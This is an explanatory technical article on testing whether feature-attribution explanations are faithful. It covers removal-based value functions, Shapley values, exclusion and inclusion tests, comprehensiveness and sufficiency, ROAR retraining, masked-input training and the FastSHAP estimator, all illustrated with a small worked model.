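# Evaluating Feature-Attribution Methods: Retrospective and Prospective Tests of Faithfulness

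## Feature attribution and the two ways to test it

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's prediction for a single input. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, each representing how much that feature contributed to the prediction. The features might be income, age and existing debt for a loan application, while for an image they are its pixels and for a sentence its words. A positive number means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative number means it pushed the output down.

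Engineers use attributions on models too complicated to read directly, such as deep networks and large collections of decision trees. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone relying on an attribution therefore needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones.

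### What "faithful" means

A good attribution is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse with it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

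On their view, asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

That definition is loose, and researchers haven't agreed on a tighter one. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for language models and found that researchers mostly define faithfulness ad hoc, by whichever test they happen to run. They have many tests to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

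A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because people have labelled the test set. Explanations have no such labels, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, and it is hard to see who could supply them, so an attribution can't simply be compared with the true explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that influence the model. Faithfulness concerns only the second. An outline of the bird in a photograph can't show which features a bird classifier uses, because the classifier may rely partly on the background. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation for real data "fundamentally ill-defined."

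Researchers can get around the problem by building cases where they know what the model must be using. Lyu and colleagues describe one way to do this with film reviews. Researchers first reassign the reviews' labels at random, so that the text no longer predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in the reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. Failing this test counts against a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a natural problem, because the test is artificially simple.

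There is a further difficulty, which remains even for someone who knows the model completely. Take this one:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 5. Three of those units come from x₁, and the other two come from a product that is zero if either x₂ or x₃ is zero. The formula doesn't determine how to divide those two units between x₂ and x₃, so an attribution method has to supply its own convention. For a large class of methods, that convention starts with a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent.

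### Removing a feature

A value function, written v(S), defines the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. It is needed because most models cannot run on a partial input, so the missing features have to be filled in somehow. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they fill in the missing features, which model behaviour they look at, and how they summarise the results. In their account, a proper removal rule gives a value that depends only on the features in S. Blurring part of a photograph breaks this condition because a large object, such as a mountain, is still visible after blurring.

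Three rules are common:

- With a fixed baseline, every missing feature takes a preset value, such as zero, a grey pixel or the feature's average: v(S) = f(x_S, b), where x_S holds the known values and b the preset ones.
- With marginal sampling, the missing features take values drawn from the dataset without regard to the known ones, and v(S) is the average output over many draws: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
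- With conditional sampling, the draws come only from cases that agree with the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The choice can change the value a good deal. Suppose that in the data x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and x₃ always equals x₂. With a baseline of zeros, the value of knowing only that x₂ = 1 is f(0, 1, 0) = 0. Under marginal sampling, x₁ and x₃ each average one half, so the value is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Under conditional sampling, x₃ has to be 1 as well, so the value is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

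None of the three is clearly the right one. Marginal sampling runs the model on inputs with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, a combination that never occurs in this data, and the model's behaviour there may be arbitrary. Conditional sampling avoids such inputs, but it requires estimating how the missing features are distributed given every possible set of known ones, which is hard. It can also give credit to a feature the model ignores, which some users will find odd. If the data had a fourth column that always equals x₁, that column would earn credit because knowing its value reveals x₁, even though the formula for f doesn't use it.

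*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used method SHAP, connects the three rules. It defines SHAP with conditional expectations, then allows two assumptions that make the computation feasible. Assuming that the features are independent turns conditional sampling into marginal sampling. Also assuming that the model is linear turns marginal sampling into a single baseline at the features' averages. When these assumptions are false, the shortcuts compute something other than SHAP values as the paper defines them.

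### The Shapley value

Once there is a value function, something still has to turn its many values into one number per feature. The most popular choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let the features arrive one at a time, in some order. Credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. For feature i out of d features, this comes to

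φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For the model above, take the baseline (0, 0, 0) and the input (1, 1, 1). There are eight sets of features. The value is 0 for the empty set and for x₂ or x₃ alone; 3 for x₁ alone and for x₁ with either one of the others; 2 for x₂ and x₃ together; and 5 for all three. The six possible orders give these credits:

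| Order of arrival | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever of x₂ and x₃ is added second completes the product and is credited with its full value of 2. Each is second in half the orders, so each averages 1. The formula gives the same result. For x₂, only the sets {x₃}, with weight 1/6, and {x₁, x₃}, with weight 1/3, contribute. Adding x₂ to either set changes the value by 2, so φ₂ = 2/6 + 2/3 = 1. The Shapley values are (3, 1, 1).

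They add up to 5, and this is no accident. In each row of the table the credits run from the value of the empty set to the value of the full set without a gap, so they must sum to the difference. In general, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, here 5 − 0. Game theorists call this property efficiency; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. (With either kind of sampling, the model's average output takes the place of the baseline output.)

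Shapley proved that his is the only division with this property that also treats interchangeable members alike, gives nothing to members who never change the value, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. The proof takes the value function as given, but that function depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example changes to (0, 1, 0), so that x₂ counts as 1 even when absent, the Shapley values become (3, 0, 2), even though the model, input and prediction stay the same. As Sarpong and Commey argue with a similar product, both sets of values are valid relative to their baselines because they make different comparisons.

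The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of sets doubles with each new feature, from eight here to more than a million at twenty features, which Sarpong and Commey say is about the practical limit for exact calculation. Beyond that, users have to rely on estimates, so they have to consider whether the estimates are accurate as well as whether Shapley values were what they wanted.

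### Retrospective and prospective tests

Researchers have no true explanation to compare an attribution against, so they run the model on other inputs and check whether it behaves as the attribution implies. The tests differ in which other inputs they use.

A retrospective test uses the same input that the attribution method explained. The scorer makes copies of the input with some features hidden, in an order set by the attribution, and measures how the output changes. For example, for each of 30 sales series, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ranked the positions in the input by attributed importance, masked them from the top of the ranking down, and compared the change in the forecast with the change from masking in random order. It also ran the reverse procedure, revealing positions one by one. The attribution order beat random order in both procedures, in every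 repetition.

In a prospective test, a person or procedure studies the attributions for one set of inputs and then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs that have not been explained. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this without human subjects. They compute explanations on training data only and convert them into one curve per feature that relates the feature's value to its effect. To predict the output at a new point, they read each feature's effect off its curve and add up the effects. The score is how closely these sums track the model's outputs.

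| | Retrospective test | Prospective test |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer receives | the model and the input x | the model and a set of inputs A |
| The scorer receives | x, its attribution, and the model to run on altered copies | the attributions for A, then new inputs B without attributions |
| The score comes from | altered copies of x | the inputs in B |
| A good result | the output changes most when the top-ranked features go or return | the predictions for B match the model's outputs |

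The labels "retrospective" and "prospective" are this reference's own. The literature has many names for the tests and uses some of them loosely. Retrospective tests include those usually called deletion and insertion in work on images, and their counterparts in work on text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how well the top features alone preserve the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call the general idea "erasure".

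Prospective tests are mostly called simulatability, predictive power or predictive fidelity. Lyu and colleagues describe predictive tests as using explanations to predict the model's decisions, rather than the correct answers, on unseen examples. An observer can often guess many of those decisions from the inputs alone, so researchers commonly count only the improvement from the explanations.

The term "fidelity" does not reliably indicate whether a test is retrospective or prospective. Chen, Subhash and colleagues note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that authors use it interchangeably with faithfulness, and they collect formulas for it that measure different things. One formula averages the error of a single overall explanation across all inputs, which is a prospective test if those inputs are new. Another samples small changes around one explained input, which is a retrospective test.

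The term "simulatability" also needs care, because some studies give the observer a new input together with its explanation and ask for the model's output. This test is not prospective in the sense used here. Shapley values would make it trivial, since an observer who has the values (3, 1, 1) and knows that the baseline output is 0 can add them to get 5 without learning how the model treats any other input.

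### Why held-out data does not make a test prospective

Deletion scores on held-out images do not show that the explanations predicted anything about new cases, even though testing on held-out data (data kept back from training) is normally the mark of an honest test in machine learning. The explainer receives each held-out image and produces an attribution for it before the scorer hides any of its pixels, so every scored copy comes from an image the explainer has already seen whole.

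The confusion is easiest to fall into with explainers that are themselves trained networks, such as FastSHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a single pass. A held-out set is useful for testing these explainers because it shows whether they can still produce good attributions for inputs outside their training data. But a deletion score does not measure whether a person who has read a hundred of these attributions could predict the model's output on the next input before the explainer has processed it.

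A prospective test must leave the scored inputs unexplained, but this does not guarantee that the test is meaningful. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a natural-looking method that predicts the model's output at a new point from the explained points nearby. It sums the attributions at each nearby point, averages these totals with more weight on closer points, and adds back the baseline. This uses no explanation of the new point. By the efficiency property, however, each total is the model's output at that point minus the baseline, so the method only averages the model's outputs at neighbouring points. Replacing every attribution with invented numbers that have the same totals, such as (0, 0, 5) in place of (3, 1, 1), would not change the score.

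## Inclusion and exclusion tests

An exclusion test hides the features of an explained input one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records how fast the model's output falls. An inclusion test starts with every feature hidden, reveals them in the same order, and records how fast the output recovers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both tests for image classifiers and called them deletion and insertion. They wanted a score that didn't depend on object outlines drawn by people, since a classifier may rely partly on the background.

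### From a ranking to a score

Both tests follow the same steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Remove or reveal them in that order, singly or in batches, and run the model after each step.
3. Plot the output against the share of features removed or revealed, and take the area under the curve.
4. Do the same with the features in random order, for comparison.

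With a good ranking, the exclusion curve drops early and leaves a small area under it, while the inclusion curve rises early and leaves a large one. Write N for the set of all d features, Tₖ for the k features at the top of the ranking, and v for the value function. Then

exclusion area = (1/d) Σ ½ [v(N ∖ Tₖ₋₁) + v(N ∖ Tₖ)]

inclusion area = (1/d) Σ ½ [v(Tₖ₋₁) + v(Tₖ)]

where both sums run from k = 1 to k = d. Each term is the average height of one strip under the curve. A classifier's output is a probability, so its areas already lie between 0 and 1. For other models, it helps to rescale the curve so that 0 stands for everything hidden and 1 for everything visible.

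For the earlier model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are (3, 1, 1). They rank x₁ first and tie the other two, so we break the tie by removing x₂ before x₃. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 2, removing x₂ lowers it to 0, and removing x₃ changes nothing. The three strips under this curve have average heights of 3.5, 1 and 0, so the area is 4.5/3 = 1.5, or 0.30 after dividing by the full output of 5.

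| Order | Exclusion curve | Exclusion area | Inclusion curve | Inclusion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 0.57 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 0.57 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 0.30 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.41 | | 0.41 |

The Shapley ranking scores better than the average order on both tests, and the order x₂, x₃, x₁ scores worse on both. The tests use only the ranking, so the attributions (3, 1, 1), (300, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, −3) all get the scores in the top row, although only (3, 1, 1) adds up to the output.

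Removing features in one order leaves the same sets of features visible as revealing them in the opposite order. A ranking's exclusion area therefore equals the inclusion area of the reversed ranking, provided both tests hide features in the same way. Often they don't. Petsiuk and colleagues started the inclusion test from a blurred image because a region revealed on a plain canvas can introduce spurious evidence. For example, an oval patch may look like a balloon. For exclusion, they painted the removed regions a constant colour because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Their inclusion and exclusion scores therefore use different value functions.

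Exclusion tests also start with inputs close to the real image, while inclusion tests start close to the baseline. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors exclusion for this reason. It also reports that sharply concentrated attributions do better on exclusion and spread-out ones do better on inclusion, so the ranking of two methods can reverse between the tests because of how concentrated their attributions are. Most studies insert or remove every pixel, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, and their scores aren't comparable with the rest.

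### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text usually measure the change in the output at a few cut-off points. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two such measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − v(N ∖ Tₖ)

sufficiency = f(x) − v(Tₖ)

Here f(x) is the model's probability for its predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important words should lower the output. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the output should hardly fall when only the important words are kept. In the running example, choosing x₁ as the top feature gives a comprehensiveness of 5 − 2 = 3 and a sufficiency of 5 − 3 = 2. Choosing x₂ instead gives a comprehensiveness of 2 and a sufficiency of 5, which are both worse. DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the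 words to avoid depending on one value of k.

Their results show why these scores mean little without a random ranking for comparison. They ranked words by attention, the weights that a network gives to different words as it combines them. This ranking had a sufficiency of 0.097 on film reviews and 0.022 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where a lower score is better. A random ranking scored 0.330 on the reviews and 0.005 on BoolQ. Attention was therefore far better than chance on the reviews but slightly worse than chance on BoolQ, despite its better score there. The BoolQ model was poor at its task, and its output hardly changed whichever words the researchers removed.

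LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input, had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. But on five of the seven, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. If comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, attention was often more plausible than LIME but less faithful.

### Scores that use the size of the attributions

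If attributions are meant to measure each feature's contribution, not just rank the features, then the attributions of a group of features should predict how far the output falls when those features are removed. Two common scores test this.

Faithfulness correlation takes many sets S of features and computes, across those sets, the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drop:

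corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S , f(x) − v(N ∖ S) )

The online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists several versions. They differ mainly in whether the sets contain single features, small groups or a fixed number of features.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any change to the input, not only removal. If I is a random change, then

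infidelity = E[ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

and lower is better. In the running example every feature goes from 1 to 0 when it is absent, so I is a list of ones and zeros and I · φ is just the sum of the attributions of the removed features. The table below gives equal weight to each of the seven ways to remove at least one feature.

| Attribution | Exclusion area | Inclusion area | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
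|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| (30, 10, 10) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 808 |
| (300, 2, 1) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 50,406 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 2.86 |

Correlation ignores overall scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten does not change it, and the absurd value of 300 barely affects it. Infidelity is sensitive to both, but it rates (1, 3, 2), which puts the most important feature last, as far better than (30, 10, 10), which has the ranking right. Which of these explanations is worse depends on whether the user wants to know what matters most or how much the output would change.

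Even (3, 1, 1) doesn't have the lowest infidelity here. The attribution (3.25, 1.25, 1.25) gets 0.36, although it adds up to 5.75 and the output is only 5. Yeh and colleagues explain why this can happen: the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the scorer makes and how often. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Shapley values are best when a set of s features gets a weight proportional to

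(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With three features, single features and pairs get the same weight. Removing all three gets an infinite weight, because d − s is then zero, and this forces the attributions to add up to 5. A comparison by infidelity can thus favour a method simply because the scorer's changes resemble the ones from which the method computes its attributions.

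### An application to sales forecasts

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, from September 2026, applies the ranking tests outside images and text. Its model forecasts the next 16 days of sales from the last 90 days of sales and promotions for 174,685 series from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita. The evaluation uses 30 of these series, drawn at random.

A sales forecast has no class probability, so the study plots the size of the change in the forecast. The curves therefore move in the opposite directions from those for a class probability. With a good ranking, the exclusion curve rises faster than it does with a random ranking, and the inclusion curve falls towards zero faster. The score for each series is the gap between the attribution curve and the random curve. The gap averaged 0.217 for exclusion and 0.271 for inclusion, and t-tests against a gap of zero gave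 p-values of about 0.00003 and 0.003. Because the attributions depend on a random draw of background data, the study repeated the analysis with five draws. The average gaps stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 for exclusion and between 0.269 and 0.284 for inclusion.

That is good evidence that the ranking beats chance on average, but weaker evidence about any one forecast. The standard deviation across series was 0.24 for exclusion and 0.44 for inclusion, so the ranking probably did worse than chance for some of the 30 series. It is also not quite clear which method passed the test. The study's proposed explanation reveals named groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or the promotions, in a fixed order and records each change in the forecast. The tests instead use a ranking of individual positions, which appears to come from a SHAP estimator.

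Nearly every test of this kind is also open to doubt because it evaluates a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The forecaster was trained on full 90-day histories, but the test evaluates it on histories with many positions masked.

### The problem with masked inputs

Machine-learning models are reliable, if at all, only on inputs like their training data. A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey or a sentence with half its words missing is usually unlike that data. When the model's output falls on such an input, the cause may be the loss of important features or the unfamiliarity of the altered input.

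Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original classifier couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

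The effect can make random removal look better than removal guided by attributions. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detects security flaws in code and rated one snippet as certainly vulnerable. For each of two attribution methods, deleting the 20% of words with the highest attributions lowered the rating by about 72 percentage points, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88. A random ranking contains no information about the model, so in this case the drop can't measure how good the ranking is.

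Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual statement of the problem is too weak. They say there is no ambiguity about how one particular trained model responds when features are removed. They object that the response may come from accidents of training rather than from anything the model learned. Suppose a network is trained on a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for a word, a method replaces the word with a special mask token and measures the change. The token never appeared in training for this task, so the network's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. That output is used in the explanation of every word in the dictionary, so the attributions partly reflect the random seed, although readers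 expect them to show what the model learned from data.

Choosing a better way to hide words helps somewhat. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten training runs of each on two datasets. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Each method hid the same words, so any difference had to come from the method. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the hidden words. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best alternative, even though it is the closest of the five to conditional sampling, which in theory should keep the inputs realistic.

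### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute attributions for every training and test image and replace each image's top-ranked pixels with the average colour. Then they train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, the new classifier should do badly. Unfamiliarity with altered images can't explain the poor accuracy, because the classifier trained on images like them.

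An initial experiment used artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, to compare feature removal with and without retraining the model. It evaluated the worst possible ranking, which put those four features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking wrongly appeared to be good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to disappear, which is the correct result for this ranking.

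The main experiment covered 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections. Some popular methods did worse than random removal at every level from 10% to 90%: gradients, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input). Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal. They combine the attributions for several noisy copies of an image by averaging their squares and taking their variance, respectively.

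Retraining takes a lot of compute. The full study needed five training runs on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 runs. Retraining also means that the score comes from a different classifier than the attributions. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original model. They concede that the absence of a drop is harder to interpret, since the same information may remain elsewhere in the image.

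*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that even a drop in accuracy can mislead. Its counterexample has two binary features and a label that always equals the first one. The model's attributions put each feature on top half the time, so removing the top feature destroys the label information only half the time. If these attributions are replaced with a ranking that always puts the first feature on top, removing the top feature always destroys the label information. The ROAR score improves, although the new ranking has nothing to do with the model. ROAR detects whether the removed features were informative about the label, but a model does not necessarily use informative features.

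They found the same thing in practice by blurring the attributions. Blurring uses only the attributions, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with an accuracy of 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. Neighbouring pixels make it easy to fill in scattered gaps but not a missing bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of the winners' lead may come from the shape of what they removed and not from information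 about the model.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, March 2026) defends the attribution methods that failed ROAR, tracing much of the failure to negative attributions. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "zebra" and weaker evidence for "tiger". In a photograph of a zebra, the stripes get a high attribution, so ROAR removes them. In a photograph of a tiger, they can get a negative attribution, because they raise the zebra score more than the tiger score. This puts them at the bottom of the ranking, so ROAR leaves them in. In the altered dataset, every photograph with stripes then shows a tiger. The new classifier learns this rule and its accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the attribution method poorly even though the method described the original classifier correctly.

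One repair is to rank features by the size of the attribution and ignore the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer instead to keep the top-ranked features, hide the rest, and treat high accuracy as the sign of a good attribution. To save time, they also avoid training from scratch. In their fastest version, they freeze the original network except for its last layer, which they adjust using 10% of the data for 10% of the usual training time. This is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

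Cai and colleagues compared gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, as Hooker and colleagues had found, and integrated gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets. They count this consistency in favour of their tests, since in theory integrated gradients should win. This argument is weak. Researchers need these tests because nobody knows which attributions are right, so a ranking that matches the designers' expectations is little reason to trust a test. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and retraining, but this barely separated good attributions from bad ones.

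The larger experiments didn't entirely follow the theory either. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with one standard network but no better than random with another, the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel. For example, f = (x₁ − x₂)² is 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), and integrated gradients gives both features 0. Yet removing either feature alone changes the output to 1. The Shapley values are also (0, 0), because they must be equal and add up to zero.

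### Models trained to accept masks

Another solution is to train the model on masked inputs before explaining it, so that the masked inputs used in the test resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example, with the same label but a random 50% to 95% of its words hidden. The resulting models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six text datasets. With words hidden, they were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models, and the method of hiding words no longer made much difference.

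Training the model on sentences with most of the words missing changed the scores a great deal. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points out of 100. Hase and colleagues infer that high scores are easier to get when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, because it is then easy to find a set of words whose removal sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. That is probably part of the explanation. But the training may also have made the model rely less on any particular word, in which case the lower score partly reflects a change in the model and not only a correction to the measurement.

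Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They reject retraining after removal because it requires too much computation, evaluates a different model from the one in use, and leaks the correct label, since the choice of which words to remove can reveal the answer. (Hase and colleagues also object that EVAL-X evaluates a different model, because it scores explanations with a separate model trained on masked inputs.) Madsen and colleagues instead fine-tune RoBERTa once, masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leaving the other half unmasked.

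Madsen and colleagues then check that training the models with masks worked. Madsen's *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?* reports that these models lose no accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets. When every word is masked, they guess the most common class, which is the best possible guess without any information, while ordinary models do worse. For partly masked text, Madsen and colleagues use a statistical test that compares the network's internal activations on that text with those on randomly masked validation data. The test found no problems in the models trained with masks but did find problems in many ordinary models.

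In their exclusion test, they mask the top 10% of the words, then recompute the attributions before choosing the next 10%. If two words carry the same information, the second may matter only after the first is masked, and a ranking made at the start would miss this. On a scale where 0% is a random ranking and 100% is the best possible one, integrated gradients often scored two to five times as high as in an earlier version of the test that used retraining. Both the test and the model changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from a better test and how much from a model that is easier to explain.

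This approach requires control over training. Someone auditing a model that a company has already deployed would have to fine-tune it first, and the audit would then apply to the fine-tuned version. New models could include masking from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in masked text, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. On average, it comes within about 10% of the benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

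When a model has been trained to accept masked inputs, researchers can also search directly for the explanation with the best score. In Madsen's experiments, the strongest methods were masking words one at a time and a search that tries many masking orders and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues also recommend search for such models. They allowed each method about 1,000 model runs per explanation. A very crude method, which draws random sets of words and returns the one with the best score, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

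## Amortised Shapley estimators and how they are scored

An explanation method that runs the model 1,000 times for every input is too slow for some uses. A bank, for example, may want to explain a fraud alert within milliseconds. An amortised explainer does most of the computation in advance. Engineers train a network once, on many inputs, to output attributions directly, and explaining a new input then takes a single pass through that network. Most of these explainers estimate Shapley values.

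### Shapley values as a regression

An exact Shapley calculation covers 4,096 subsets for 12 features and about 10⁵⁹ for an image divided into 196 patches. The problem is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates the values by regression. It looks for the numbers φᵢ whose sums best match the value function across sets of features:

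minimise Σ w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ over i in S]²

subject to Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅)

The weight w(S) depends only on the size of S and is the same weight for which Shapley values minimise infidelity. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the running example, f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the six feature sets other than the empty set and the full set have equal weight.

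| Visible features | v(S) | Sum of the Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The squared errors of (3, 1, 1) add up to 4, and no other three numbers that sum to 5 give a smaller total. The total for (2, 1.5, 1.5) is 7. The errors can't all be zero because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce a product.

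When there are too many sets to list, KernelSHAP draws a random sample of them, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and solves the regression on the sample. The weights favour very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see. With 196 patches, for example, KernelSHAP draws a set of one patch 49 times as often as a set of 98. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which explains models that process images and text, an accurate estimate can take thousands of model runs per input. KernelSHAP also has to start again for every new input and class.

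### How FastSHAP trains an explainer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, replaced these separate regressions with a single network, φ(x, y; θ), which takes an input x and outputs one attribution per feature for each class y. They trained its weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ) over i in S )² ]

where v is the value function for input x and class y. The average runs over inputs from the training data, classes drawn with equal probability, and sets drawn as in KernelSHAP. This is KernelSHAP's regression error averaged over inputs. True Shapley values appear nowhere in it, so nobody has to compute them for a training set.

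Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input, a class and a set of features S.
2. Run the explainer to get an attribution for every feature.
3. Compare the sum of these attributions with v(N) − v(∅), and add an equal share of the difference to each one.
4. Compute v(S) − v(∅) and compare it with the sum of the corrected attributions in S.
5. Adjust θ to reduce the squared difference.

Suppose the network outputs (2.5, 1, 0.9) in the running example. These add up to 4.4 instead of 5, so step 3 adds 0.2 to each and gives (2.7, 1.2, 1.1). The correction always moves the estimates closer to the true values unless they already have the right sum. Here the squared distance from (3, 1, 1) falls from 0.26 to 0.14. If S contains x₁ and x₂, the attributions predict 3.9, the value function gives 3, and the squared difference is 0.81.

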